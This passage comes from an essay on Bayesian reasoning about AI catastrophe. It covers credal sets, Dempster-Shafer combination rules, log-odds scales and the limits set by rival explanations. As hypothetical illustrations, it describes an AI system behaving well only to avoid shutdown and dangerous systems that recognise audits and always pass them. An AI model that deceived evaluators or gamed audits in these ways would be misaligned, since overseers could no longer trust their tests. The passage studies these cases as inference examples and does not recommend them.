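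*Belief inertia and awareness-evidence commutativity* (Xu 2025) argues that inertia can make people's beliefs depend on the order in which they gain evidence and become aware of new possibilities. For example, one person might hear that an AI system could deceive its evaluators and then see some test results, while another sees the same results first and hears about the possibility later. They would end up with the same ideas and the same evidence, but their beliefs could still differ. Xu finds this difficult to accept, and even someone who shares Joyce's relaxed attitude to inertia might object to it.

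### Removing members that predicted badly

If the extreme members cause the trouble, the most direct remedy is to remove those that predicted the evidence poorly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions this idea, inspired by work by Wilson and Cattaneo, and says it needs more development.

Suppose the test result has a 50% chance given doom and a 5% chance otherwise. A member with a credence of p in doom gave this result a probability of 0.5p + 0.05(1 − p) = 0.05 + 0.45p, which approaches 0.5 as p approaches 1. Suppose we remove every member that gave the result less than half of that maximum, or below 0.25. This leaves members with a credence of at least 0.444. We then conditionalize the remaining members as usual, which raises the lowest odds of doom from 4:5 to 8:1. The set has gone from (0, 1) to [0.889, 1).

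The person has now learned something, but how much she learns from the same evidence depends on the cut-off. If we remove members whose predictions were less than a fifth as good as the best, her set becomes [0.556, 1). With a cut-off of nine tenths, it becomes [0.988, 1). With a cut-off of one tenth, we remove no members and her set remains (0, 1).

Vallinder considers a version with a fixed cut-off, which removes any member that assigned the evidence a probability below the cut-off. He identifies two problems: the order in which the person receives the evidence can affect her final set, and the set can become empty.

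A second test result shows how both happen. Suppose it has a 5% chance given doom and a 50% chance otherwise, and the two results are independent given whether doom is coming. The second result exactly cancels the first, so a sharp credence returns to its starting value. Now suppose someone starts with the vacuous set and, after each result, removes any member that gave it less than half the highest probability any member did. She ends up with [0.444, 1) if the result favouring doom comes first and (0, 0.556] if the result favouring safety does. If she learns both at once, she keeps the whole set (0, 1), because every member gave the pair the same probability. With a fixed cut-off of 0.25, she has no members left after the second result, because every member that survived the first gave the second a probability of at most 0.1.

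A relative cut-off never empties the set, since some members always come close to the best prediction. But Vallinder's more basic objection applies to both versions. A member isn't refuted just because it gave the evidence a low probability, so removing it goes beyond the evidence, which the vacuous set was supposed to avoid.

This remedy also treats the vacuous set and certainty differently. A person who is certain of doom has a set with only one member. A relative cut-off never removes that member, because no other member predicts better, so her credence in doom stays at 1. A fixed cut-off removes it after a sufficiently surprising result, which leaves her with no beliefs about doom.

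### Putting weights on members

Another approach keeps every member of the set but weights some more heavily than others. Vallinder mentions one such proposal by Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin, in which the weights represent how well the evidence supports each probability function. He also mentions one by Richard Bradley, in which a person is more confident in some probability judgements than in others. After 500 heads and 500 tails, her range for the probability of heads on the next toss still runs from 0 to 1, but she can be more confident that the probability lies between 0.48 and 0.52 than between 0.6 and 1.

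It is hard to say where the weights start and how they change. Suppose a set has three members, with credences in doom of 0.01, 0.5 and 0.99, and we give them equal weight. The test result is 50% likely if doom is coming and 5% likely if it isn't, so its probabilities under the three members are 0.0545, 0.275 and 0.4955. If we multiply each weight by the matching probability and rescale the weights to sum to 1, they become about 0.07, 0.33 and 0.60. The members' credences in doom rise to 0.092, 0.909 and 0.999, and their weighted average is 0.909.

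A person with a sharp credence of 0.5 would have reached the same answer from the same result. If the weights behave like probabilities, averaging with them turns the set back into a single number, and starting with equal weights amounts to treating the possibilities equally, the procedure that gave two answers for the urn. A weighting scheme can avoid this by using weights that don't behave like probabilities, but it then needs its own rules for changing them. Vallinder finds these proposals promising but says they need much more detail before anyone can judge them.

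### Belief, Plausibility and Dempster's rule

Lohn's proposal for P(doom) replaces credal sets with a method based on work by Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer in the 1960s and 1970s. An expert divides a total of 1 into three amounts, which Lohn writes as [C, N, I]: C for certainty that there will be a catastrophe, N for certainty that there won't be one, and I for ignorance. Belief in catastrophe is C, the strength of the evidence for it. Plausibility is C + I, or equivalently 1 − N, where N is the strength of the evidence against catastrophe.

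He illustrates this with a die that has a star on one side, two blank sides and three sides that nobody has seen. For rolling a star, the triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6], so Belief is 1/6 and Plausibility is 4/6. In another example, a witness who is 80% reliable accuses Colonel Mustard. Belief in his guilt is then 80%, and the other 20% counts as ignorance because an unreliable accusation isn't evidence of innocence.

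To combine two independent experts, we multiply each amount in one triplet by each amount in the other:

C = C₁C₂ + C₁I₂ + I₁C₂

N = N₁N₂ + N₁I₂ + I₁N₂

I = I₁I₂

K = C₁N₂ + N₁C₂

K measures the conflict between one expert's certainty of catastrophe and the other's certainty of safety. Dempster's rule discards K and divides C, N and I by 1 − K so that they add up to 1 again. Ronald Yager's rule instead adds K to I, treating disagreement as a sign of ignorance.

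Lohn tries this on two invented experts who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If the rest of each assessment is ignorance, the experts don't conflict, and their combined Belief is 0.32 with a Plausibility of 1. If they instead assign the rest to no catastrophe, the conflict is 0.29. Dempster's rule then gives a Belief and a Plausibility of 0.042, while Yager's gives a Belief of 0.03 and a Plausibility of 0.32. The same two estimates can therefore lead to very different conclusions, depending on what the experts meant by the remainder.

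Complete ignorance is the triplet [0, 0, 1]. Its Belief is 0 and its Plausibility is 1, the same extremes as the vacuous set. But if we put I₁ = 1 into the formulas, every product containing C₁ or N₁ disappears, leaving C = C₂, N = N₂ and I = I₂. The ignorant person therefore adopts whatever opinion she combines with her own.

Full certainty of catastrophe is [1, 0, 0]. Combining it with another triplet gives C = C₂ + I₂, N = 0, I = 0 and K = N₂. Dividing by 1 − N₂, which equals C₂ + I₂, returns [1, 0, 0]. The only exception is when the other triplet represents full certainty of safety, because the rule then requires dividing 0 by 0. Certainty is therefore as immovable under Dempster's rule as under conditionalization, but complete ignorance becomes the easiest state to change, so the two states no longer respond to evidence alike.

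The table below shows what happens when people with various starting triplets combine them with a fairly reassuring assessment, [0.1, 0.7, 0.2].

| Starting point | After Dempster's rule | After Yager's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Complete ignorance, [0, 0, 1] | [0.1, 0.7, 0.2] | [0.1, 0.7, 0.2] |
| Even chance, [0.5, 0.5, 0] | [0.25, 0.75, 0] | [0.15, 0.45, 0.4] |
| 99.9% sure of doom, [0.999, 0.001, 0] | [0.997, 0.003, 0] | [0.300, 0.001, 0.699] |
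| Certain of doom, [1, 0, 0] | [1, 0, 0] | [0.3, 0, 0.7] |

Yager's rule does move certainty. The person who was certain of doom now has a Belief of 0.3, although her Plausibility is still 1 because the rule assigns the conflict to ignorance. If she hears a second independent assessment identical to the first, her triplet becomes [0.16, 0.49, 0.35], with more support for safety than for doom. But the result depends on how she groups the evidence. If she combines the two reassuring assessments with each other first and only then with her own certainty, she gets [0.23, 0, 0.77], with no support for safety.

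### Learning too easily

Under Dempster's rule, a completely ignorant person avoids belief inertia because the evidence is a triplet, an opinion she can simply adopt, rather than a Bayes factor, which needs starting odds to multiply. This also makes her gullible. If the first expert she meets is fully certain of doom, combining her [0, 0, 1] with the expert's [1, 0, 0] makes her fully certain too, and Dempster's rule can't move her after that.

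Discounting the expert for unreliability helps. In Lohn's example, an analyst trusts an expert only 30%, which turns [0.2, 0.8, 0] into [0.06, 0.24, 0.7] by moving the other 70% of the belief into ignorance. An ignorant person who adopts this is still far from certain of anything. But the analyst has to estimate the expert's reliability, and Lohn points out that this may or may not be easier than estimating whether the expert is right.

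Triplets also show that forecasters with the same P(doom) can differ greatly in how open they are to evidence. Lohn converts a triplet to a probability with the formula C / (C + N), so two forecasters who both say 25% might hold [0.25, 0.75, 0] and [0.001, 0.003, 0.996]. Suppose both hear a half-reliable warning of catastrophe, [0.5, 0, 0.5]. Under Dempster's rule, the first forecaster, who has no ignorance, moves to [0.4, 0.6, 0], a probability of 40%. The second, who is almost entirely ignorant, moves to about [0.500, 0.002, 0.499], which the formula converts to a probability of 99.7%. It is reasonable for the second forecaster to move further, but 99.7% is far too high after one half-reliable warning. The formula leaves out ignorance, so her Belief of 0.5 describes her position better.

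Lohn acknowledges that both rules assume the experts have independent evidence. If the experts have read the same articles about AI risk, combining their estimates counts those articles twice. In that case he recommends logarithmic pooling, which gives something closer to an average. He also acknowledges that the techniques can produce "strange and varied outcomes" and that none is best in every case. He adds that experts have more practice in estimating probabilities than in estimating Belief and Plausibility, and that all three put numbers on something that may be unknowable. He recommends the method mainly as a way to think and communicate more clearly about risk, and does not claim that it will be more accurate.

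One of the strange outcomes follows a well-known example by Lotfi Zadeh. Suppose one expert is 99% certain of extinction and 1% certain that humanity will survive under AI control, while another is 99% certain that all will go well and 1% certain of survival under AI control. Survival under AI control is the only outcome both experts consider possible, though both think it very unlikely. Dempster's rule discards everything else as conflict and gives that outcome a Belief of 1. Yager's rule gives it 0.0001 and assigns the rest to ignorance, which seems much more sensible.

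Gong and Meng (2017), in *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating*, show that these difficulties are hard to avoid. They compare Dempster's rule with the generalized Bayes rule, which conditionalizes every member of a set and takes the lowest and highest results, and with the Geometric rule, a counterpart to Dempster's that uses the lowest probabilities instead of the highest. Dempster's rule can narrow a range that runs from 0 to 1, but they prove that the other two never can.

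Dempster's rule can narrow a vacuous set even when the evidence looks worthless. In one of their examples, someone tosses a fair coin while a champion boxer fights a champion wrestler, and we have no idea who will win. A witness to both events tells us that the coin landed heads if and only if the boxer won. Dempster's rule then narrows the boxer's chance of winning from anywhere between 0 and 1 to exactly one half. It would have given the same result if the witness had said that the coin landed heads if and only if the boxer lost. We could therefore have known before hearing the witness that we would settle on one half, so it is hard to see what we learned.

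The generalized Bayes rule leaves the boxer's chance anywhere between 0 and 1, as one would expect. But after we hear the witness, it also widens the probability of heads from exactly one half to the full range from 0 to 1, an effect called dilation. This happens because the members of the set that gave the boxer a high chance of winning now give heads a high probability, while those that favored the wrestler now give heads a low one. A vacuous set can therefore resist evidence about its own subject and also make a precise belief about something else vacuous.

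The more serious objection to Dempster's rule is that it can lead to what Gong and Meng call sure loss. Three prisoners, A, B and C, know that one of them, chosen at random, will receive parole and the other two will die. A asks the guard to name one of the other two who will die. If both will die, nobody knows which one the guard would prefer to name. Before the guard answers, A's chance of living is 1/3. Dempster's rule raises it to 1/2 whether the guard names B or C. If A priced bets by these probabilities, he would sell a ticket paying £1 on his own survival for about 33p, then buy it back for 50p after the guard answered, losing about 17p whichever name he heard. The Geometric rule is no better here, because it lowers his chance of living to 0 in both cases.

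The generalized Bayes rule never leads to sure loss, so many statisticians regard it as the only proper way to update a set of probabilities. None of the three rules both avoids sure loss and lets a person learn from complete ignorance. Being open to sure loss would still be a fault in reasoning about P(doom), even though nobody could settle a bet on human extinction. A forecaster who knows that her probability will be higher tomorrow, whatever she finds out, has no good reason to keep the lower one today.

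## Near-certainty: how far a given piece of evidence moves 99.9% or 0.1%

A forecaster who puts the chance of doom at 99.9% updates by the same arithmetic as one who puts it at 50%. Suppose a test result is ten times more probable if AI is safe than if doom is coming. The first forecaster's odds on doom fall from 999:1 to 99.9:1, which lowers her probability to 99.0%. The second's fall from 1:1 to 1:10, which lowers his to 9.1%. Their log-odds change by the same amount, but her probability falls by 0.9 percentage points and his by 41.

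A sceptic at 0.1% moves by the same amount in the opposite direction, about 0.9 points. A result favouring catastrophe by a factor of 10 turns his odds of 1 to 999 into 10 to 999, which raises his credence to 0.99%.

Suppose the forecaster at 99.9% sees three more reassuring results, each independent of the others and as strong as the first. Over the four results, her credence falls from 99.9% to 99.0%, 90.9%, 50.0% and then 9.1%. The successive falls are 0.9, 8, 41 and 41 percentage points. The third result moves her as far as the first moved the person at 50%, so her small initial fall doesn't show that she ignores evidence.

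### The slope p(1 − p)

A weak piece of evidence shows most clearly why the same step is worth so little near the ends. Say its Bayes factor is 1 + ε, where ε is a small number such as 0.01. Conditionalization turns a credence of p into:

new credence = p(1 + ε) / (p(1 + ε) + 1 − p) = p(1 + ε) / (1 + pε)

Subtracting p gives the change:

change = p(1 − p)ε / (1 + pε)

When ε is very small, the denominator is almost 1, so the change is almost exactly p(1 − p)ε. The step in natural log-odds is almost exactly ε, so p(1 − p) is the slope that converts small steps into changes in probability. One unit of base-10 log-odds equals 2.303 natural units, so switching to base 10 multiplies every slope by 2.303 and doesn't affect the comparison between credences.

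| Starting credence | p(1 − p) | Rise from a Bayes factor of 1.01 | After a factor of 10 for doom | After a factor of 10 against doom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 points | 0.909 | 0.091 |
| 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.16 points | 0.714 | 0.024 |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.01 points | 0.092 | 0.0010 |
| 0.001 | 0.000999 | 0.001 points | 0.0099 | 0.0001 |

A small step moves a probability of 0.5 about 250 times as many points as it moves 0.001, and about 25 times as many as it moves 0.01, but only about one and a half times as many as it moves 0.2. The slope is the same at 0.999 as at 0.001 because swapping p and 1 − p doesn't change their product.

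The slope gives poor estimates for large steps because it changes with the credence. At 0.999, the slope implies that a Bayes factor of 10 against doom lowers the credence by 0.23 percentage points. The actual fall is 0.89 points, because the slope gets steeper as the credence moves towards 0.5.

### How many results it takes to reach even odds

The number of independent tenfold results needed to bring someone to even odds equals her distance from 0 on the base-10 line. It takes three from 99.9%, four from 0.01%, and eight from 99.999999%.

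The results have to be conditionally independent, which means that learning one must not change the probability of the others, whether we assume catastrophe is coming or assume it isn't. Three audits that share a blind spot don't count as three independent results, because a dangerous system that passed the first would probably pass the rest.

At a credence of exactly 1, no number of results is enough. In percentages this difference is almost invisible, because someone at 0.99999 seems to have only 0.00001 left to go before she is certain. *0 And 1 Are Not Probabilities* makes the point with two pairs of numbers. Going from 0.502 to 0.503 looks like a much longer trip than going from 0.9999 to 0.99999, but the first takes a Bayes factor of about 1.004 and the second a factor of 10. Eight nines is a long way out, but the way back has a finite length. (Whether anyone will ever meet evidence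 that strong is another matter.)

### Which distance counts?

The forecaster at 99.9% is unresponsive when the change is measured in percentage points, at least at first, but not when it is measured in log-odds. Philosophers have argued for decades about how to measure confirmation, the support that evidence gives to a hypothesis, and much of the argument is about this kind of choice between scales.

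Crupi, Festa and Buttasi (2010), in *Towards a Grammar of Bayesian Confirmation*, illustrate it with a question that some Florentine gentlemen asked Galileo in the 1620s. If a horse is worth a hundred crowns, and one person values it at ten and another at a thousand, whose estimate is worse? A priest named Tolomeo Nozzolini said the higher estimate was worse, because it was wrong by 900 crowns and the other by only 90. Galileo thought they were equally bad, because each was wrong by a factor of ten.

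Nozzolini's approach corresponds to subtracting the old probability from the new one, and Galileo's to dividing the new one by the old. Elliott Sober objected to ratios because going from 0.1 to 0.9 is surely a bigger change than going from 0.0001 to 0.001, although the first multiplies the probability by nine and the second by ten. Roberto Festa pointed out that differences have the opposite problem. A rise from one in a million to 0.1 seems more impressive than a rise from 0.7 to 0.8, but the second difference is very slightly larger.

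Log-odds give the intuitive answer in both cases. Sober's two changes are 1.9 steps and 1.0 step, and Festa's are 5.0 steps and 0.2. Log-odds also avoid a problem with plain ratios that matters for P(doom). When our forecaster goes from 0.999 to 0.990, her credence in doom shrinks by less than 1%, while her credence in survival grows almost tenfold. These are the same change of mind, so a measure should give them the same size, as log-odds do.

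In *Weight of Evidence*, the statistician I. J. Good defends measuring the strength of evidence by the logarithm of the Bayes factor, as Alan Turing and his colleagues did for codebreaking in the Second World War. Good argues that the strength of evidence against a defendant can depend only on how probable the evidence is if he is guilty and how probable it is if he is innocent, not on a juror's earlier opinion. If we measured strength in percentage points, a rise from 50% to 75% would count the same as a rise from 75% to 100%, though the first takes a Bayes factor of 3 and the second an infinite one. Evidence worth 25 points would also take someone at 90% to 115%, which is impossible.

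Turing called a tenfold change in the odds a ban. I. J. Good thought that a tenth of a ban, a Bayes factor of about 5/4, was roughly the least evidence a person can notice. That much evidence against catastrophe lowers a credence of 50% by 5.6 points, but it lowers a credence of 99.9% by only about 0.025 points. A forecaster who rounds to one decimal place could therefore notice the evidence, update correctly and still report 99.9%.

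*Confirmation Measures and Sensitivity* (2014) uses p(1 − p) to derive the same measure. A person's credence p could easily have been slightly different, and the paper argues that a measure should be equally insensitive to such small variations at every level of credence. A variation of 0.05 is small around 0.5 but enormous around 0.00001, so a small variation can't be defined as a fixed number of points. Making it proportional to p helps near 0 but treats 0.99 differently from 0.01, even though a small change in credence in doom is also a small change in credence in survival. Making it proportional to p(1 − p) solves both problems, and the logarithm of the Bayes factor then follows by calculus, up to the choice of unit.

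The proof depends on that choice of scale. The argument from doom and survival seems reasonable, but the paper also appeals to the fact that observed frequencies have a variance proportional to p(1 − p). This is less convincing, because the typical error in a frequency is the square root of the variance, and scaling by that would give a different measure, on which certainty is a finite distance away. The paper claims only that no other measure qualifies if we want to compare differences in confirmation, and it leaves open the possibility that no measure does.

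Crupi and Festa's paper also describes a stranger measure, the share of the remaining distance to certainty that the evidence covers. A tenfold result in favour of doom takes our forecaster from 99.9% to 99.99%, which is 90% of the distance she had left. The same result covers 82% of the distance for someone who starts at 50%. A tenfold result against doom takes her less than 1% of the way to 0, but takes the person at 50% 82% of the way. By this measure, she responds far more to evidence for doom than to evidence against it, even though she applies the same rule to both.

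Fitelson (1999), in *The Plurality of Bayesian Measures of Confirmation and the Problem of Measure Sensitivity*, points out that many arguments about confirmation depend, often implicitly, on the choice of measure. The complaint that near-certain people don't learn is a good example. Hájek and Joyce, in *Confirmation*, describe three responses. One can argue that a particular measure is correct, rely only on claims that hold under every reasonable measure, or, as Joyce prefers, say that different measures capture different, complementary kinds of support.

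Even the second, most cautious response separates near-certainty from certainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) shows that the standard difference and ratio measures, for probabilities and for odds, always agree on whether evidence supports a claim but disagree about how much. The forecaster at 99.9% has moved towards safety on all of these measures. Joyce seems right that log-odds are suited to measuring the effect of the evidence, and percentage points to judging how much harm to expect.

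### What log-odds leave out

Expected loss is the probability of a disaster multiplied by its size, so it changes in proportion to the number of percentage points the probability moves. If the disaster would kill 8 billion people, a fall from 99.9% to 99.0% lowers expected deaths by about 71 million, while a fall from 50% to 9.1% lowers them by about 3.3 billion. The same test result caused both falls, but the difference should matter to someone deciding how much to spend on prevention.

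*Bayes' rule*, on the mathematics website Arbital, recommends log-odds partly because the gap between one in a hundred and one in a million feels much bigger than the gap between 11% and 10%. A reader replied that raising a probability from 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to 10⁻⁹⁹ matters far less than raising it from 1% to 10%, though each multiplies the odds by about ten. The reader is right about what matters in practice, but the two changes would take about the same amount of evidence, which is what log-odds measure.

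Near 0% and 100%, log-odds also exaggerate small errors in the probabilities people report. Someone who says 99.9% might have any credence from 99.85% to 99.95%, and the odds at the top of that range are three times the odds at the bottom. Across an equally wide range centered on 50%, the odds differ by a factor of only 1.004. If a forecaster says 99.9% on Monday and 99.99% on Friday, her log-odds have moved as far as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10 would move them, but the change may reflect only a gloomier mood.

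A shift in log-odds also doesn't show how likely a person thinks doom is afterwards. The same reassuring result moves a forecaster at 50% and one at 99.999999% by the same amount in log-odds, but the first now thinks doom unlikely and the second is still almost sure of it.

The encyclopedia's supplement, *Examples, Tables, and Proof Sketches*, calls this the difference between incremental and total evidence. Joe belongs to a population in which 3% of people use heroin, and he tests positive on a test that catches 95% of users but also flags 10% of non-users. The result multiplies the odds that he uses heroin by 9.5, almost a full step. That is strong incremental evidence, but it raises the probability to only 22.7%, so the total evidence is still weak.

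### When 0.9 points matter more than 10

Suppose a £5 million precaution would certainly prevent a disaster that costs £1 billion. If we care only about expected cost, the precaution is worth buying when the probability of the disaster is above 0.5%.

At a probability of 0.1%, the expected loss is £1 million and the precaution is a waste of money. At 1%, the expected loss is £10 million and we should buy it. At 50% or 60%, the expected loss is £500 million or £600 million, and we should buy it either way. The 10-point rise from 50% to 60% doesn't change the decision, even though the 0.9-point rise from 0.1% to 1% does.

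Log-odds rank these two changes correctly, at 1.0 step and about 0.2 of a step, only because of where we put the threshold. If the precaution cost £550 million, the threshold would be 55%, and only the rise from 50% to 60% would change the decision, not the rise from 0.1% to 1%. As Good says, the right action depends on utilities as well as evidence, so we can't measure how much a change of mind matters from probabilities alone.

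Precautions against AI catastrophe range from a cheap audit to a worldwide ban, and each has its own threshold, the probability of catastrophe above which it is worthwhile. If the thresholds were spread evenly between 0% and 100%, the number crossed when a person's estimate changed would be proportional to the change in percentage points. If they were spread evenly over a range of log-odds, the number crossed within that range would be proportional to the change in log-odds. Many thresholds are probably low, because extinction is so bad that even expensive precautions can be worthwhile at small probabilities.

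This makes the two kinds of extreme forecaster less alike than they look on the log-odds line. A sceptic who goes from 0.1% to 1% might start to support several precautions he used to think pointless, but few policies seem to make sense at 99.9% and not at 99%.

### Near-certainty that people have earned

A fair coin has a 1 in 1,024 chance of landing heads on all of its next ten tosses, so we should be 99.9% sure that it won't. Nobody would call this confidence dogmatic, and evidence can still change it a lot. If the first nine tosses land heads, the probability of ten heads rises to 50%, because only one toss remains. Those nine heads have a Bayes factor of 1,023, about the same as three results with a Bayes factor of 10 each.

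A single observation can move a near-certain belief even further. Suppose someone holds one of a million raffle tickets, so she is 99.9999% sure she hasn't won. She then reads her number in a newspaper that prints the winning number correctly 99% of the time and otherwise prints a random wrong one. The newspaper had a 99% chance of printing her number if she won, and about a one in 100 million chance if she lost. The Bayes factor is about 99 million, so she should now be 99% sure she has won.

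Someone who is nearly certain should sometimes stay fairly confident even after seeing strong evidence against their view. In an example from Arbital, which gives no source for the figures, 1 in 100,000 blood donors has HIV and a positive screening test multiplies the odds of infection by about 500. A doctor who was 99.999% sure that a donor was healthy should still be about 99.5% sure after a positive result. It would be reasonable for the doctor to think the test was probably wrong, but stubborn to refuse a second one. If a second such test, with independent errors, is also positive, the probability of infection rises to about 71%.

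In each of these cases, the extreme credence comes from something people can check, such as the number of tickets or the rate of infection. It is only as reliable as the assumptions behind it. If there is a 1% chance that the coin has two heads, the chance of ten heads in a row is about 1.1%, so we should be only about 98.9% sure that it won't happen.

The same calculation applies to arguments about AI. Suppose a forecaster has an argument that makes doom 99.9% likely, but thinks there is a 5% chance that the argument contains a serious mistake, in which case she would say 50%. Her credence should be 0.95 × 0.999 + 0.05 × 0.5, or about 97.4%. Similarly, suppose LeCun would put the chance of doom at 10% if his reasons for dismissing it were wrong. He can then put the overall chance below 0.01% only if he thinks there is less than one chance in a thousand that those reasons are wrong.

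## Why a near-certain forecaster may seldom meet strong enough evidence

A forecaster who is 99.9% certain of catastrophe would drop to about even odds after seeing three independent results, each ten times likelier if AI is safe. But she may never see even one, because there is nearly always an explanation of an AI system's behavior that is consistent with catastrophe. She could therefore apply conditionalization perfectly all her life and still end within one or two percentage points of 99.9%.

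### Mrs Stewart's telepathy

In *Queer uses for probability theory* (2003), a chapter of his textbook, the physicist E. T. Jaynes showed how rival explanations weaken evidence. His example, in the section called *Mrs Stewart's telepathic powers*, is a card-guessing experiment that Soal and Bateman described in 1954. By chance alone, Gloria Stewart should have guessed about 7,420 cards correctly in 37,100 trials, with a standard deviation of 77. Her reported score was 9,410, which is 25.8 standard deviations above the number expected by chance.

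Mrs Stewart's score is about 10¹³⁶ times more probable if she could guess 25.4% of the cards than if she guessed at random with a 20% chance each time. Jaynes gave telepathy a prior probability of about one in ten billion. Multiplying those odds by 10¹³⁶ would make him more certain of telepathy than of almost anything else, yet he still didn't believe in it. The calculation compares telepathy only with chance and leaves out mistakes in the records, a hidden mirror, a decision to omit her bad days, and fraud. Jaynes called all of these "deception", including the innocent ones.

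Suppose there is a 1% chance of deception, and deception would produce the score as easily as telepathy would. The score is then only about 100 times more likely with telepathy than without it. Jaynes's credence in telepathy rises from one in ten billion to one in a hundred million, and nearly all his remaining credence goes to deception. He wrote that sensational reports have the opposite of their intended effect. That is slightly too strong, since his credence in telepathy does rise here, but a more sensational score wouldn't raise it further.

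The same limit applies to any claim X. Let d be the probability that error, deceit or anything else would produce the evidence E if X is false. The evidence can't have a probability above 1 if X is true, so:

Bayes factor = p(E | X) / p(E | not-X) ≤ 1 / d

If d is 0.01, the Bayes factor can't exceed 100. Someone who starts with a credence of 0.001 has odds of 1 to 999, so the evidence can raise her odds to at most 100 to 999, a credence of about 0.09. If d is 0.1, her credence can't exceed 0.01. To reach even odds, she would have to be about 99.9% sure that nothing else would have produced the evidence.

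### Explanations on both sides

Anthropic reported a largely automated cyberattack in November 2025. According to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*, LeCun responded that the company was "scaring everyone with dubious studies". After the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, a commenter quoted in Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* called OpenAI's story a marketing pitch. Suppose a sceptic puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 0.1% and thinks an equally alarming report would appear one time in five even if no catastrophe were coming. The report can then multiply his odds by at most 5, which would raise his estimate to 0.5%.

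Proof that the report was honest would move the sceptic less than one might expect. A real attack can also happen in a world that never has a catastrophe, because AI systems might break out of their tests for years while the labs gradually learn to contain them. The sceptic's d has to include those worlds as well as the ones where somebody lied.

Pessimists can explain an AI system's good behaviour without concluding that it is safe. A system that intended to act against people later would have a reason to behave well while they could still switch it off. Suppose the chance of seeing reassuring behaviour is 30% if doom is coming and 100% if it isn't. Seeing that behaviour would then multiply the odds of doom by 0.3. A forecaster who started with a credence of 0.999 in doom would fall only to 0.997, while one who started at 0.5 would fall to 0.23.

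Both camps can be reasoning correctly when they doubt a surprising report, and either can still be wrong. Jaynes points out that in Laplace's youth educated people dismissed meteorites as folklore. They changed their minds after a fall at L'Aigle in 1803 left fragments that French scientists could study. Jaynes himself met disbelief at first when he and G. L. Bretthorst found a way of analysing signals that improved resolution by orders of magnitude. He thought everyone would have believed a claimed improvement of 50% at once, but that colleagues found it easier to believe the two were charlatans than that any method could be so good. Jaynes and Bretthorst gave away programs so that doubters could try the method on their own data, which removed deception as an explanation.

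In the formula, they made d smaller. An AI lab would probably persuade sceptics more effectively by letting them run its experiments than by publishing a more frightening result.

### Evidence with a shared source of error

Many weak results can add up to strong evidence. The reassuring behaviour above favours safety by a factor of 3.33, and six results of that strength would multiply to about 1,370, enough to bring a 99.9% forecast of catastrophe below 50%. But we can multiply these factors only if the results are conditionally independent, and a system that behaves well to avoid being switched off would do so all six times.

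Say a safe system passes every audit, while most dangerous systems pass any given audit 10% of the time. If that were true of all dangerous systems, three passes would bring someone 99.9% sure that the system was dangerous down to 50%. Now suppose that 5% of dangerous systems can tell when they are being audited and always pass. The chance that a dangerous system passes n audits is:

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1ⁿ

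This is 0.145 for one audit and 0.051 for three, and it never falls below 0.05, so the combined Bayes factor never exceeds 20. Three passes now lower her estimate from 99.9% to 98.1%, and a thousand more would lower it only to 98.0%. Someone who started at 50% would be below 5% after the first three. A different kind of test could lower her estimate further. If researchers could also inspect the system's internal workings, and a dangerous system had an independent one in twenty chance of fooling them, the limit would rise to 400 and she could get down to about 71%.

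Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, show that unanimous evidence can even become less convincing as it grows. In one example, a police line-up, they estimate from earlier experiments that a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. They then suppose a 1% chance that something has biased the line-up, so that each witness picks the suspect 90% of the time whether or not he is guilty. If the probability of guilt starts at 50%, three unanimous witnesses raise it to about 94%. Further witnesses who agree lower it, to about 52% after thirteen. Witnesses at an unbiased line-up make so many mistakes that thirteen are very unlikely to agree, so bias becomes a much better explanation. Gunn and colleagues find the same idea in ancient Jewish law, under which the Sanhedrin acquitted a defendant whom all the judges had found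 guilty.

This doesn't happen in the audit example because a safe system always passes, so a perfect record is no surprise. If a safe system failed one audit in ten through bad luck, its chance of passing 29 in a row would be 4.7%. That is slightly less than the 5% chance that a dangerous system recognises audits, so 29 straight passes would be evidence of danger.

*The Spirit of Cromwell's Rule* attributes the unreasonable results that Bayesian models sometimes give in extreme cases to the simplified way textbooks represent inferences, not to Bayesian reasoning itself. The remedy is to ask how probable all the evidence is together if the claim is true, and how probable if it is false. *Relative plausibility versus probabilism* (2026), a paper on legal proof, points out that assessing evidence together can also make it stronger. If two witnesses who have never met tell the same strange story,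 it is very unlikely that both invented it, so together they may be more convincing than their separate testimonies would suggest. Two labs that independently discovered the same unexpected kind of deception would be a similar case.

The same check applies to Yampolskiy's extra nines. If the people he counts have read the same books and make the same assumptions about superintelligence, each later person adds much less than one nine to his estimate.

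### Years in which nothing happens

A forecaster who expects doom by some date can also learn from its failure to arrive. Suppose she thinks that doom, if it is coming, has a 50% chance of arriving by 2040, and 2040 passes safely. Surviving that long was certain in a safe world and 50% likely in a doomed one, so the Bayes factor is 2 in favour of safety. A credence in doom of 0.99 falls to 0.98, and a credence of 0.5 falls to 0.33.

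Years without a catastrophe become stronger evidence as the deadline approaches. Suppose someone is 99% sure that AI will cause a catastrophe within fifty years, and thinks it equally likely to happen in any of those years. After 25 years without one, she is still 98% sure. After 40 she is 95% sure, and after 49 she is 66% sure. Most of the fall in her confidence comes in the last decade, and she may die of other causes before then.

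Shorter forecasts are easier to test. If someone were 99% sure of catastrophe and expected 90% of the danger to fall within the next three years, three years without a catastrophe would lower his estimate to 91%. Yampolskiy's claim is conditional on superintelligence, so years without a catastrophe don't test it until somebody builds one.

The forecaster whose estimate is near zero has a worse problem, because quiet years only make him more confident and extinction would leave nobody to correct him. He can learn only from warnings that people survive. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) recommends checking whether an estimate of a huge risk also predicts how often smaller disasters of the same kind should occur, because people can count those.

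A debate about particle colliders gives one reason to doubt that survival is evidence about AI risk. Physicists had argued that colliders were safe because cosmic rays cause similar collisions in nature without destroying planets. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom replied in 2005 that the Earth's survival isn't enough to show this, since observers in a very dangerous universe would also find themselves on one of the few surviving planets. If this applied to AI, forecasters couldn't lower their P(doom) just because they were still alive. But the cases seem different. Someone who gives herself a 50% chance of surviving until 2040 has made a prediction she might not live to check, and if she survives, conditionalization requires her to take that into account.

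### Extreme credences and stubborn ones

Rival explanations and shared errors limit how strong anyone's evidence can be. Some forecasters are also hard to persuade because of how they arrived at their probability, largely regardless of how extreme it is.

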